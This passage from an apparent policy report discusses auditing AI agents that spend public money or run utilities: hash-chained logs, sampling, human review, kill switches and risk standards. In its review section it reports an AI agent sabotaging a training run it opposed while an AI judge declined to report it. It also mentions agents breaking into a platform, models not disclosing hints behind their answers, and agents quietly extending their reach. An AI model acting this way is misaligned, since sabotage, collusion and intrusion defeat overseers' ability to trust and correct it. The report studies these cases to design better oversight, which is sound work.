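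Linked records can still leave the legal position unclear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not whether anyone validly granted the authority or who is legally responsible. The finance director's signature in the example does little to establish authority if the director had no power to approve advances.

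### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require large online platforms to admit agents that act for consumers, and require those agents to keep real-time, auditable records. The standards institute NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and actions. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee.

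The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would do little to protect public money. It covers agents that act for consumers, not ministries, and it doesn't say who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. According to Luitel, it also wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems. The June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office let users tell an agent to delete its records. Officials shouldn't be able to do that with records of public payments, though the option may suit private shoppers.

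### How chained hashes reveal changes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the hash before it, so a change to one entry affects every later hash. A toy version, with amounts in thousands of euros, is

hash = remainder when (7 × previous hash + amount) is divided by 97

| Payment | Amount | Original hash | Hash after someone changes the second amount to 85 |
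|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 25 | 14 | 74 |
| Third | 60 | 61 | 93 |

An auditor who wrote down the last hash, 61, will recalculate it, get 93 and know that someone has altered the log. With this toy formula, anyone could find a different record with the same hash by doing a little arithmetic. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed to make that impractical.

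A person who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it. The ministry therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control, such as the national audit office. If it does so every midnight, an insider can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the previous midnight.

A hash chain can't reveal a payment that nobody logged, though comparing the log with the bank statement would. It also can't show whether the data were accurate when they were recorded. A forged insurance certificate has a valid hash, and a hash chain at Taum Sauk would have preserved the incorrect water-level readings.

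### Actions and stated reasons

A language model can also write down why it chose a supplier, but that explanation is itself model output and may not give the real cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are old now, but an auditor should treat any model's stated reasons as a lead to follow up and rely on the log for what happened.

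Auditors can test a reason by changing one fact and running the decision again. *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, describes this method for detecting discrimination. Suppose the boiler agent rejects a bid and gives slow delivery as the reason. If it accepts the same bid under another company's name, delivery time wasn't the whole explanation. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor would need many runs of each version and access to the exact model that made the decision. Hiding the names from the agent isn't a reliable fix, because other details may reveal the same information.

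### What a random sample can find

Auditors can't examine every payment closely, so they often check a random sample. If a share p of payments is wrong and the auditor checks n of them, then

chance of finding at least one wrong payment = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5 per cent of payments wrong and a sample of 59, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95 per cent. Rarer errors need much larger samples:

| Wrong payments | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
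|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| A single payment in 100,000 | 95,000 |

A sample of 59 payments has only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of including a single disastrous payment among 100,000. If the sample contains no errors, that gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of all payments are wrong. An agent making 10,000 payments a day could therefore still be making almost 500 ordinary errors daily.

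Sampling works best when errors are common, as they were in Michigan. If 93 per cent of fraud findings are wrong, a random sample of two has a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one wrong finding. But the auditor has to recognise the error. An auditor who checked only that Robodebt had correctly divided each income by 26 would have passed every case.

To catch large errors, auditors can sample euros instead of payments. They might pick every 100,000th euro spent and examine the payment it belongs to, which ensures that they look at every payment of €100,000 or more. This method misses guarantees and other promises that cost nothing at first, so the ministry needs a separate list of them, ranked by the most they could cost.

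Some problems appear only across a series of decisions. Suppose an agent gradually raises its advances to suppliers from 10 to 40 per cent of the contract price, giving a plausible reason each time. An auditor who judges each payment separately may approve them all. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recommends reviewing long sequences of actions to see whether a system is extending its reach or making its work harder to reconstruct and undo.

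### What public auditors ask

National audit offices mostly examine the controls around an algorithm. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* explains how the Netherlands Court of Audit does this. Its auditors read documents, interview staff and rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They rate the risk from an ineffective control as high, but may lower that rating if the context or other safeguards reduce the danger. They then decide whether the algorithm meets the requirements and whether to report a shortcoming to the minister. In 2022, only three of the nine algorithms they audited met all the basic requirements. Problems with the other six included poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

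Riksrevisjonen asks who can change a system, what the system logs, who monitors the logs and whether the supplier has agreed to keep adequate logs. It scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and reports a percentage for each area. Here too, averages can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks on nine questions and zero on a tenth, about logging, would score 90 per cent, so a ministry should check the individual scores.

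The UK's National Audit Office and its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have produced an auditing catalogue. It covers a system's whole life, from governance and data to changes and monitoring in use. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests that audit committees ask whether their organisation has documented its principles on risk appetite and traceability.

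Many governments would struggle to answer such questions. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), by audit institutions in 12 countries including Albania, found that governments did not consistently monitor and evaluate their AI projects. When they measured results, they often focused more on efficiency than on service quality and risk.

### A day of approvals

Human approval can stop a bad payment before the money leaves, but only if people have time to read what they approve. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a filter flags 2 per cent of them. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing the 200 flagged payments takes about 33 hours a day, or nearly seven hours each for five people.

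Four reviewers leave 32 payments a day unread, so 640 suppliers are waiting after 20 working days. A single reviewer can avoid a backlog only by spending about two minutes on each payment.

Most flagged payments will be fine, which makes the reviewers' work harder. Suppose ten of the day's payments are wrong and the filter flags eight of them. The reviewers must find those eight among 200 flagged payments, and someone who approved everything would be right 96 per cent of the time. If they catch six, four wrong payments still go out, including two that no person saw.

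Canada's guide is stricter than this example. It calls for a confirmation step whenever an agent spends money, approves something or updates a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. Reviewing all 10,000 payments for ten minutes each would take about 240 people. The guide tells departments to plan for staffing the reviews and managing reviewer fatigue. A department that works out how many reviewers it needs might decide to give its agent less to do.

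A second AI system could review payments faster, but it may share the first one's faults. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. He recommends giving the reviewer a different task or independent information, and sometimes building it separately. For example, a reviewer that gets company accounts directly from the business register could catch an error in the agent's copy.

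### Do reviewers rely too much on the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Those given a very reliable but imperfect computer aid performed worse than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments showed it was wrong. A payment reviewer could make the same mistakes by ignoring payments the filter didn't flag, or by accepting the agent's recommendation despite a suspicious invoice.

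But officials don't always trust a computer more than a colleague. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe three experiments they ran in the Netherlands, one with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination.

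Review design can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the advice only after making their own decision, after a wait, or on request. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation, but they still followed it too often. Participants most disliked the most effective designs, so a ministry that chose its review screen by staff satisfaction could choose a less effective one.

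A second flight study by Skitka and colleagues, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A ministry should therefore judge reviewers on accuracy rather than on how many payments they clear.

Canada's guide suggests that human experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand and compare results, which also keeps their skills fresh. The ministry could test its reviewers directly by planting fake bad payments. If the reviewers stop only 12 of 20, human approval misses about 40 per cent of errors like those.

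### Contesting a decision

The people a decision affects often know facts that the system and its reviewers don't. A student accused of owing money under Robodebt knew when their job had ended. Riksrevisjonen asks whether people affected by automated decisions can demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and usually requires a way to contest the ones it permits. Only individuals have those rights, so a company that loses a boiler contract has to rely on procurement law.

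To contest a decision, a person needs a timely notice, the data behind the decision, and a reviewer with the power to change it. Michigan's unemployment agency didn't send proper notices. Debt collection should stop during the appeal, because a family that has to pay first may miss rent before it wins.

Appeals are a useful but biased warning signal. Few people complain about a payment that is too generous, and a school may never learn that the agent passed over its application. Correcting cases one by one also leaves the cause in place, as it did with Robodebt. The ministry could set a rule in advance, such as suspending the agent if more than 20 of the last 100 appeals succeed.

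### Stopping the loss in time

A record prevents a loss only if someone reads it while they can still stop or reverse the action. As a rough guide,

loss = rate of loss × time taken to notice, decide and stop

If a faulty agent wastes €1 million a day, a monthly audit may find the problem only after €30 million is gone, while a daily check would limit the loss to €1–2 million. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so reviewing even a perfect log the next morning could not have limited the loss. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to DeBardeleben, which explained the intrusion but came too late to prevent it.

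Public bodies can run some checks before they act rather than afterward. KDZ's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Auditing as a Tool for Improving Management* (2026) describes how Spain's public comptrollers do some of their checks before an authority acts. EU procurement law also makes authorities wait, usually at least ten days, between announcing the winner of a large contract and signing it, so that losing bidders can object.

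The ministry could apply the same idea by holding the first payment to any new supplier for 48 hours. An error found in that time would cost nothing to reverse. Urgent payments, such as those for heating oil in January, would need a faster route, and fraudsters would try to use it.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent itself. Canada's guide calls for a switch outside the agent's control, a named person responsible for the agent, and a deputy for when that person is away. If the responsible person leaves, the department should pause the agent unless someone else takes over. Staff should practise using the switch so they don't have to improvise as Knight's technicians did.

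Operators can rarely hold commands to physical equipment for 48 hours, and they can't reverse some failures, such as a reservoir overflowing. An automatic check therefore has to run before each command, and the audit trail mainly helps engineers prevent future accidents.

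## What levels of risk do governments and utilities already accept?

An auditor or a runtime monitor needs a level of risk to check a system against. Safety regulators, grid planners and finance ministries have already set such levels, though not for autonomous software. Some limit a person's chance of dying, others limit electricity shortages, and others limit the share of payments that are wrong, so the levels aren't interchangeable.

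### Limits on the chance of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions. It defined them in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Region | Worker's yearly chance of death | Yearly chance for a member of the public |
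|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in unusual circumstances | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if reduced as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

HSE based these limits on risks people already ran. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most any large group of British workers ordinarily faced. HSE set a limit ten times stricter for the public because an employer or plant imposes the risk on them. A yearly risk of 1 in a million is far below the ordinary risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

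Limits on one person's risk don't distinguish 50 separate deaths from one accident that kills 50 people. HSE therefore also proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure came from studies of Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and gas sites on the Thames.

The limits are easy to misuse. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry applies them. One possible mistake is to compare each hazard separately with a limit meant for a person's total risk. Ten hazards that each carry a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing the same worker would each pass, but together they come to five times the limit. HSE also warned, in a document published by the nuclear regulator ONR, that the nuclear limits don't automatically suit other industries.

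### As low as reasonably practicable

When a risk is in the middle region, below the upper limit, an organisation must still reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE explains that the organisation must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a spillway would cut the yearly chance of a reservoir collapse that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 50 years it would prevent 0.045 deaths on average. If the owner values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £90,000, leaving aside damage to property. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a £500,000 spillway. But if a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the owner must spend up to £900,000 and so has to build the spillway.

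HSE has no fixed formula for that multiple. The 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station used figures from 2, for low risks to the public, to 10, for high risks. Under the HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the owner also subtracts any savings, such as lower repair bills, from the cost of the measure.

The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the safety magazine SHP, notes that the case was a personal-injury claim and came long before the 1974 law that HSE enforces. HSE treats Edwards as the key case but acknowledges that courts have given little guidance. Owners therefore can't be certain in advance how much a court would require them to spend.

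### Does accepting a risk make it acceptable?

HSE's use of existing risks as a guide resembles a method the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly suitable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident records could show what risks people accept. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits, such as using electricity.

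In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested that assumption by asking 76 members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the risks were too high, which suggests that people may put up with a risk because they have no say in it or no better option. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result still shows that people can tolerate a risk without approving of it.

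In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and four colleagues compared expert judgement, past practice and formal cost-benefit analysis as ways to set a limit, and found none adequate alone. They argued that people accept options rather than risks, so no level of risk is acceptable in every situation. Bid B's 1 per cent chance of disaster might be acceptable if the only alternative were another winter without heating, but not when Bid A is available.

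### One day in ten years

Most North American grid planners try to secure enough generation that supply falls short of demand on no more than one day in ten years, on average. They call the average number of such days the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE). ESIG (2024), an association of energy specialists, notes that such targets influence billions of dollars of investment. In *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011), the US energy regulator, FERC, approved a rule that requires planners in one region to assess their supplies against this target every year.

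The target of one day in ten years has little calculation behind it. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2022), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, traces the method to 1947 and the figure to the 1960s, and calls the figure arbitrary. Early engineers wanted to balance the cost of shortages against the cost of preventing them, but later planners mostly took the figure as given.

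Planners also disagree about what "one day in ten years" means. *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022), published by WECC, which oversees grid reliability in the western US, reports that many utilities convert the standard to 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. This is a much looser target, because the original standard counts a day with a one-hour shortage as a whole day. A grid with one-hour shortages on 24 different days in a decade would meet the hourly version but have 24 times as many shortage days as the daily version allows.

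Texas has added limits on the worst cases. After a winter storm in 2021 left millions of people without power, the state ordered a new standard, which ERCOT's *Reliability Standard* (2026) explains. ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, simulates thousands of possible outcomes for a year and checks three limits:

- shortages must average no more than 0.1 a year
- the largest must be small enough for the operator to rotate the power cuts safely among customers
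- the longest must last less than 12 hours

Two grids that each have one shortage every ten years both meet the limit on frequency. If one grid's shortages last an hour and the other's last three days, only the first meets the limit on duration. The standard doesn't cover power cuts from broken lines or failed equipment, so a grid could still meet the standard if an AI controller rerouted power badly and blacked out a city.

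A grid can fall short of its reliability standard. In July 2026 PJM (2026), which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, announced that its latest auction had secured 6,831 megawatts less than the one-in-ten-year standard requires for 2028–29. The previous auction also fell short. PJM expects to operate with smaller reserves and more risk, though this doesn't necessarily mean blackouts. It planned to buy the missing capacity separately, but in September the federal regulator suspended the plan for five months, partly over who should pay, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026).

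### How Britain arrived at three hours

Britain calculated its standard from costs. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) compares the price of another power station with the harm from power cuts. One extra megawatt of gas-fired capacity costs about £47,180 a year. In each hour of shortage it supplies one more megawatt-hour, which customers value at £16,950. The extra capacity is worth buying as long as

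hours of shortage a year × £16,950 > £47,180

The two sides are equal at 47,180 ÷ 16,950 = 2.78 hours, which the government rounded to three. Preventing the remaining shortages would cost customers more than the shortages do.

The £16,950 is the value of lost load, an estimate of what an undelivered megawatt-hour costs customers. Researchers asked households and small businesses how much money they would want to accept various power cuts, and how much they would pay to avoid them. The government used the answers to the first question, which were higher, reasoning that people already feel entitled to a reliable supply. It left out large industrial customers because it assumed they could adjust their own use.

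The answer depends heavily on whose losses count and what a power station costs:

| Value of lost load, per megawatt-hour | Hours a year if capacity is cheap | Central cost | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35,490 (small businesses) | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| £16,950 (weighted average) | 1.88 | 2.78 | 3.91 |
| £10,290 (homes) | 3.10 | 4.59 | 6.43 |

The government kept the three-hour standard in July 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Capacity Market reset* (2026). It also kept its estimate that new capacity costs £49,000 per megawatt a year after subtracting what a plant earns elsewhere. Dividing that cost by £16,950 gives 2.89 hours, which still rounds to three.

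NERA's newer survey, *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, puts the value of lost load at £23,271 per megawatt-hour, close to the old estimate of £23,575 in 2025 prices. Dividing the old capacity cost by the new value gives about two hours, but this mixes prices from different years.

Consultants at NERA doubt that a single figure per megawatt-hour is useful. People mind a power cut more in winter, but they also use more electricity then. Suppose a household would want £12 in compensation for a winter cut of 2 kilowatt-hours and £8 for a summer cut of 1 kilowatt-hour. The winter cut is worse, but its value per kilowatt-hour is £6, compared with £8 for the summer cut, so a controller that used the per-unit figure to choose when to cut supply would choose winter.

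### Britain is more cautious than its standard

In practice Britain buys much more security than the three-hour standard requires. The *Winter Outlook 2025–26* and *Winter Outlook 2026-27* from NESO, the system operator, each forecast less than 0.1 hours of expected shortage over the winter.

DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), by independent advisers to the energy department, explains how NESO, the electricity system operator, chooses how much capacity to buy. For each amount it might buy, NESO works out the cost of being wrong in a range of scenarios. It then picks the amount with the lowest worst-case cost. In 2026 it added another 0.4 gigawatts to one of its targets to keep the same level of caution as before. Ministers have generally accepted this approach, and the energy minister approved the latest totals in a letter, *Security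 of Electricity Supply* (Shanks, 2026).

The panel expects a system operator to lean towards buying too much capacity, because it would share the blame for a blackout but pays nothing for the surplus. This is the reverse of limited liability, where the decision-maker escapes part of the loss. The panel has no evidence that the operator has substantially exploited its position, but it wants the government to reconsider the standard and the old figures behind it.

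The three hours can also include time when no one loses power. British law counts a shortage from the moment the operator has to take special measures, such as lowering the voltage, and these usually prevent disconnections. The value of lost load, however, is based on the cost of real disconnections. Allowing an AI controller three hours of blackouts a year would be a misreading of the standard.

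### How many payments may be wrong?

For public money, the closest equivalent to these limits is a set of US thresholds for improper payments. An improper payment is one that an agency shouldn't have made or that was for the wrong amount, including an underpayment. Under the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, a programme's improper payments, together with those it can't verify, are significant if they exceed either

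- $10 million and 1.5 per cent of the programme's spending, or
- $100 million, whatever the percentage.

A $1 billion programme with $12 million of improper payments is below the threshold because its rate is only 1.2 per cent, while a $20 billion programme with $150 million is above it, despite a lower rate of 0.75 per cent. An agency with a programme above the threshold must estimate and report that programme's improper payments every year and plan how to reduce them. The agency fails to comply with the law if the rate for any programme reaches 10 per cent.

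Congress did not calculate these figures from the harm that errors cause. A 2010 law lowered the threshold from 2.5 per cent. An agency must still try to recover overpayments below the threshold, so the figures do not permit it to waste money.

The thresholds measure only whether payments follow the rules. If the boiler agent chose Bid B by the correct procedure and the supplier then went bankrupt, the payments could all be proper even if Bid B was an unwise choice. This kind of measure would also not have counted Robodebt's errors, because the scheme wrongly demanded money from people instead of paying it to them.

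### The Treasury's scale of risk appetite

The UK government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) accompanies the Treasury's handbook on risk, the *Orange Book*. It lets a public body choose one of five levels for each type of risk. For financial risk, they are roughly:

| Level | Attitude to losing money |
|---|---|
| Averse | Avoiding any loss is a key aim |
| Minimal | Accepts a very limited loss if it is essential to the work |
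| Cautious | Prefers safe options, with little possible loss and some chance of gain |
| Open | Invests for benefit and keeps possible losses to a tolerable level |
| Eager | Invests for the greatest benefit and accepts possible losses, with controls |

The scale is more useful than a single overall label because a body can be "eager" about new technology and "averse" to breaking the law. But the levels don't include amounts or probabilities. Two officials in a "cautious" ministry could disagree about Bid B, one pointing to its average loss of €500,000 and the other to the possible loss of €50 million. The ministry would have to add its own numbers before any software could apply the scale.

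### Should a government care about risk at all?

Britain's three-hour calculation is risk-neutral because it multiplies average hours by average value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the best-known defence of that approach in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970). They proved that when a government spreads a project's gains and losses over enough taxpayers, the total cost of bearing the risk becomes negligible. The government should then choose the project with the highest expected value, even if every taxpayer is risk-averse.

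The cost of a risk here means how much people would give up to receive the average result for certain. If twice as many taxpayers share a project, each one's stake halves and the cost of the risk to each falls to about a quarter. There are twice as many people, so the total cost halves. For n taxpayers with risk-aversion coefficient a,

total cost of risk ≈ a × V ÷ 2n

where V is the variance of the project's result, the average squared distance from its mean. For Bid B, V is about 26.8 trillion square euros. With an illustrative coefficient of 0.00005 per euro and 10 million taxpayers, the total cost of the risk is about €67. Bid B is better than Bid A by €480,000 on average, so the government should take it.

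Even the hundred contracts with one shared cause of failure would pass this test. The possible loss is €5 billion, or €500 per taxpayer. The cost of the risk is about €670,000, compared with an average advantage of €48 million. Correlation between contracts increases the risk, but a large enough country can still bear it.

The theorem assumes that a project's results are independent of taxpayers' other income. If they are not, the total cost of risk has a second part:

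total cost of risk ≈ a × C + a × V ÷ 2n

C is the covariance between the project's result and one taxpayer's other income, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. The first part doesn't shrink as the number of taxpayers grows. Suppose boiler suppliers mostly collapse in recessions, and each taxpayer is on average €6,000 poorer when that happens. The cost of Bid B's risk then rises from €67 to more than €150,000, however large the country is.

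Each taxpayer's share of the loss also has to be small. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a blackout that would cost €100 billion, shared equally among 10 million taxpayers. The expected loss is €100 each, but the blackout would cost each taxpayer €10,000, and with the same coefficient a taxpayer would pay about €129 to avoid the risk. Choosing by expected value would undervalue protection against that blackout by more than a fifth.

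The theorem also doesn't apply if the losses fall on a few people. If 1,000 households had to share all of Bid B's gains and losses, each would face a 1 per cent chance of losing €50,000. Each would pay about €350 to avoid the bid, even though it makes money on average. Some harms can't be divided at all, as Anthony Fisher argued about pollution in *Environmental Externalities and the Arrow-Lind Public Investment Theorem* (1973). If a treatment plant contaminates a city's water, for example, adding more residents doesn't make the water safer for anyone.

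Defenders of the theorem can reply that these are reasons to adjust the calculation rather than abandon it. Arrow and Lind applied the result only to gains and losses that the government spreads among taxpayers, and wanted analysts to allow for risk that private individuals bear. An analyst can also estimate the cost of correlation and subtract it. For ordinary contracts the adjustment may be small, and a ministry that chose the more cautious Bid A over Bid B for all 400 schools would give up €192 million on average.

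That reply is convincing for the repair bills, which taxpayers share, but weaker for the closed schools. Counting the closures as part of a €50 million loss doesn't spread the harm across the country unless the government compensates the families, and compensation would come too late to keep the children warm.

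## Why is acceptable risk hard to specify for an autonomous system?

Regulators, grid planners and finance ministries wrote their risk standards for people to apply, and people can use judgement when a number doesn't fit the case. Whoever deploys an autonomous system has to supply that judgement in advance. Otherwise the system will act on whatever attitude to risk its model picked up in training.

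### Whose attitude to risk?

The obvious choice is for the system to adopt its user's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to design an agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developer sets or tightly constrains, and users choose from the available options, as savers choose between cautious and aggressive pension funds. A design can also combine the two, so that an agent copies its user's attitude unless its developer considers that attitude unreasonable.

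The case for copying the user's attitude to risk rests mostly on respect for autonomy. If you hate gambling with your savings, an adviser who gambles with them has arguably wronged you even if the gamble succeeds. But the boiler agent's user is an official spending other people's money. An official who expects to change jobs before the supplier fails may like Bid B, while one who fears a bad headline may reject every young company. Respect for autonomy doesn't entitle either official to impose that attitude on taxpayers. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) notes that people can be at risk from an AI system simply because they depend on someone else's decisions about it. Households that can't switch water company are in that position.

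The public has no single attitude to risk that an autonomous system could copy. In one set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56 to 81 per cent of participants avoided risk, depending on the stakes and conditions, and 6 to 15 per cent sought it.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a default for such cases. When you choose for people whose attitudes you don't know, assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. A driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but doesn't need permission to arrive late because of the repair. For a choice with two possible outcomes, Buchak's formula is

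value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight it gets. If r(p) = p, this is the expected value. If r(p) = p^2.5, the worse half of the possibilities counts nearly five times as much as the better half, which Buchak tentatively puts close to the limit of reasonable caution. At that setting, Bid B is worth −€50 million + 0.99^2.5 × €52 million = €0.71 million. Bid A is worth €1 million, so the ministry should take Bid A.

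Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that erring on the side of caution is always safer. A client whose adviser is too cautious loses a chance of real gains and has grounds to complain.

### One contract or a hundred?

The answer also depends on how many decisions the ministry considers together. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. But insisting on the safe option looks unreasonable to a designer whose software will make the same choice in 100 independent emergencies. Always taking the safe option saves 100 people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

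Buchak's formula gives the same reversal for boilers, as long as the suppliers' failures are independent:

| Value in € million | One contract | 100 contracts, independent failures | 100 contracts, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Bid B, expected value | 1.48 | 148 | 148 |
| Bid B, very cautious weighting | 0.71 | 112 | 71 |

So a very cautious ministry should reject Bid B if it faces the choice once and accept it if it faces the choice 100 times, unless one fault could cause every failure, in which case it should reject the bid. The instruction "be cautious" alone does not specify which column applies.

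Thoma argues that designers have to choose one of these perspectives, and that each has a drawback. Software that copies each local decision-maker's caution will almost certainly do worse overall, but if it aims for the best average result, it will sometimes make choices that those decision-makers would never have made. A head teacher whose school closes in January could fairly refuse the blame for a risk that made sense only across 100 schools.

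For a public budget, the most defensible arrangement is for a body that answers to voters to set the agent's attitude to risk openly, and for the agent to keep to that attitude whichever official is using it. Buchak accepts that a smaller group may decide for a larger one that has authorised it, as voters authorise elected officials. But people who aren't born yet can't authorise anyone, which matters for lasting harms such as a polluted aquifer. In Buchak's example, a lax climate policy has a 5 per cent chance of reducing future people's welfare by 10,000 units and otherwise raises it by 500, while a strict policy has a 1 per cent chance of the same loss and otherwise changes nothing. The lax policy has the better average, −25 against −100. Under a very cautious weighting, which counts the worst outcomes more heavily, it is far worse, at about −764 against −248.

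Letting the model decide how much risk is acceptable would be a mistake, because models differ on whether it matters who owns the money. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, nine models chose between guaranteed tokens and an even-odds gamble worth 10 tokens on average. Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens when it played for itself and 8.0 when it played for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same way whoever it played for, even when the tokens stood for a person's money. Attitudes also shifted with the stakes. Opus 5 gave up about 5 per cent of the average payoff to avoid a $10 gamble and about 15 per cent to avoid a $10 million one, so a trial on small purchases would have underestimated its caution on large ones. All of these gambles had even odds, and a model might treat Bid B's 1 per cent risk quite differently.

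### Who loses their water?

Suppose a water company serves 100,000 households and has a worn pump. The company can keep pumping as usual and accept a 1 per cent chance that the pump fails and every household loses water for a day. It can also reduce the load on the pump by shutting off water to one district of 1,000 households for the day.

| Option | Average households cut off | Each household's chance | Most cut off at once |
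|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pumping | 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| Shut off the same district each time | 1,000 | 100% there, 0% elsewhere | 1,000 |
| Draw a district by lot | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

A controller that minimises the average has no basis for choosing among options with the same average. If it breaks the tie by operating the cheapest valve, the same district will lose its water every time.

Cutting off 1,000 households and running a 1 per cent risk of cutting off all 100,000 affect the same number of households on average, but most people would probably see a difference. Tankers can supply 1,000 households but not 100,000, so a city-wide failure may do more than 100 times the harm. On the other hand, continuing to pump gives a 99 per cent chance that nobody loses water. Thoma points out that standard decision theory can't distinguish between harming one person for certain and tossing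 a coin to decide which of two people to harm, though the coin toss seems fairer. Drawing lots to decide which households lose water seems fairer in the same way, and it doesn't put the whole city at risk. The average also gives an empty holiday home the same weight as the home of someone on dialysis.

Philosophers have not agreed on a formula for acceptable risk. Buchak (2026) sees taking risks for another person as closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people, so one framework could cover both. *Rank weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* objects that Buchak's approach to distribution leads to choices that go against what every rational person affected would prefer. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects one of the starting points of Buchak's approach, the idea that people should reason as if they had an equal chance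 of being anyone.

A water company can act before that argument is settled by setting separate limits on the average loss, the largest single failure and the most that any household may suffer, such as two days without water a year. It can also list homes and hospitals that the controller must never choose to cut off. These limits stop the controller from treating the three options as equal, though they don't make the outcome fair.

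### Fifty small risks

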